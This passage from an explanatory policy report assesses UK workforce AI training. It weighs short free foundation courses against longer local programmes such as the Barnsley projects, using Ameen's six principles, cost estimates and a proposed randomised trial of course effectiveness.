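Ameen concluded that many courses are "generic, hard to judge, or not linked to real roles". She also found that many focus on specific tools when they should teach skills that carry over to other tools. For the creative industries, she recommended guidance that does not favour particular commercial products. These points cover much of what critics had said about training from suppliers. Skills England helped to produce the research five months after it approved the foundation courses.

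Her six principles are a reasonable checklist for those courses, even if nobody has tested whether courses that follow them get better results:

| Principle | What Ameen means by it | How well a short free online course fits |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Practice on real tasks from the learner's job | Poorly, unless the maker writes versions for different jobs |
| Reachable | Easy to fit in and understand, with paid time and personal support | Well on time and cost, poorly on support |
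| Integrated | Part of the employer's systems, standards and rules | Poorly |
| Modular | Short, flexible and suitable for different starting points | Well |
| Expandable | Able to grow across roles and organisations | Well on numbers, less well on different roles |
| Sustainable | Kept up to date as AI changes | Depends on the maker |

The main strength of the foundation courses is convenience. Ameen thought a lack of capacity held employers back more than a lack of interest, and 42% of those she surveyed named cost as a barrier. A free course that fits into a coffee break addresses both problems. Generic training can also be useful, since a builder and an accountant can learn to check an AI's answer in much the same way. Skills England's 2025 report, from an earlier stage of the same fellowship, found that non-technical and responsible AI skills carry over well between industries.

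But Ameen also advised against treating AI skills as "a one-off course or a simple tool demonstration". The foundation courses are easier to defend as a first step than as someone's only training, so it matters whether people who earn the badge go on to learn more.

### The case for longer training

The Learning and Work Institute, which studies adult skills and employment, wants the government to be more ambitious. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026) summarises the report that the institute published with the Rigby Foundation on 22 September. The two organisations estimate that AI could bring a net gain of up to £80 billion by 2035, which is less than DSIT's medium case and for a date five years later. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) says they based the estimate on the central scenario of the Office for Budget Responsibility,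 the official forecaster.

They found that 25% of large firms used AI extensively, compared with 11% of small ones, and that 26% of small organisations did not use it at all. They propose a tax credit for employers who invest in skills, better training for managers, and technical qualifications that can change faster. The £80 billion depends on government and businesses strengthening the technical skills system together, so ministers can't fairly cite it as a benefit of 20-minute courses.

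The institute supports adult learning and would naturally like more money for it, but its diagnosis fits the other evidence fairly well. If small firms lack time and lack managers who can see a use for AI, a free course removes only one of their problems.

### What a fair test would look like

There is stronger evidence that AI tools help workers than that courses about them do. Public First's 2023 report cites experiments in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 55% and cut the time customer support agents took to resolve cases by 14%. Those results make it plausible that training could help, but they don't show how much a course adds for someone who could just try the tool.

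Neither *AI Works* nor Ameen's study compared trained workers with similar untrained ones, or a supplier's course with an independent one. The government could make both comparisons in one trial. Employers that want training would randomly assign staff to take Google's course, take a college course of the same length, or wait three months. Everyone would then do the same task with an AI assistant whose work contained a planted mistake. If the college group caught the mistake more often and worked as fast, the critics would have a strong practical case for changing the supplier.

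Measuring DSIT's 1% would take a large trial. If workers' output has a standard deviation of 20%, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A pilot with 100 people in each group would be far too small, but a programme that hopes to train 10 million could easily be large enough. DSIT promised to monitor the programme to measure its economic returns more accurately, and random assignment would be the most convincing way to do that.

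### The Barnsley projects

The government is also paying for a very different kind of training in Barnsley, a town in South Yorkshire that it named Britain's first "Tech Town" in February 2026. The council, the local college and smaller training firms are working with employers there. On 3 November, the Cabinet Office announced that four projects would share just over £800,000:

- Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff.
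- Atheni will train 140 people, most of them 40 or over, in six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, using each firm's own documents to help with quotes, tenders and safety paperwork.
- Fossu will work with the local YMCA, Chamber of Commerce and a group called Postnatal Minds to train 100 residents, including women returning to work.
- Optimise Cyber Solutions and Abbeydale Training will help 20 small businesses to adopt AI safely.

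The college is also running a longer course, the "AI Career Launchpad". The Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training* (August 2026) describes it as worth more than £400,000, with six months of training and paid work placements. The college will make the curriculum free for other colleges to use afterwards. A separate pilot, which takes referrals from jobcentres, helps people use AI to look for work.

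These projects fit Ameen's principles much better than a general online course does. A construction firm that practises on its own tenders will quickly find out whether AI helps. The projects also partly address the complaint by Carmi and colleagues that public money was not going to local and community organisations, although Carmi and colleagues had dismissed the Tech Town as a rebranded "smart city". The content is still mainly about using AI at work, and the trainers may well teach it with American tools. Kate Dearden, the minister for the future of work, came closer to the critics' language than most ministers have when she said that people should have the skills "to help shape how it is used".

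It is too early for results, because the four projects have had their funding for only a month and nobody on a six-month course announced in late August can have finished it. Cost will be the main difficulty. If the four projects split the money equally, Atheni's training would cost about £1,400 a person and Fossu's about £2,000. At those prices, training 10 million people would cost between £14 billion and £20 billion.

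If the gain is 1%, worth £770 a year, as DSIT assumes, Atheni's training would take almost two years to pay for itself and Fossu's more than two and a half, which is close to when Procter expects skills to go out of date. Local training of this kind would need to raise output by several per cent to be clearly good value. It might, because it is longer and built around real jobs. The government could find out by measuring performance on the same tasks before and after the training, both in the six Barnsley firms and in similar firms that had none.
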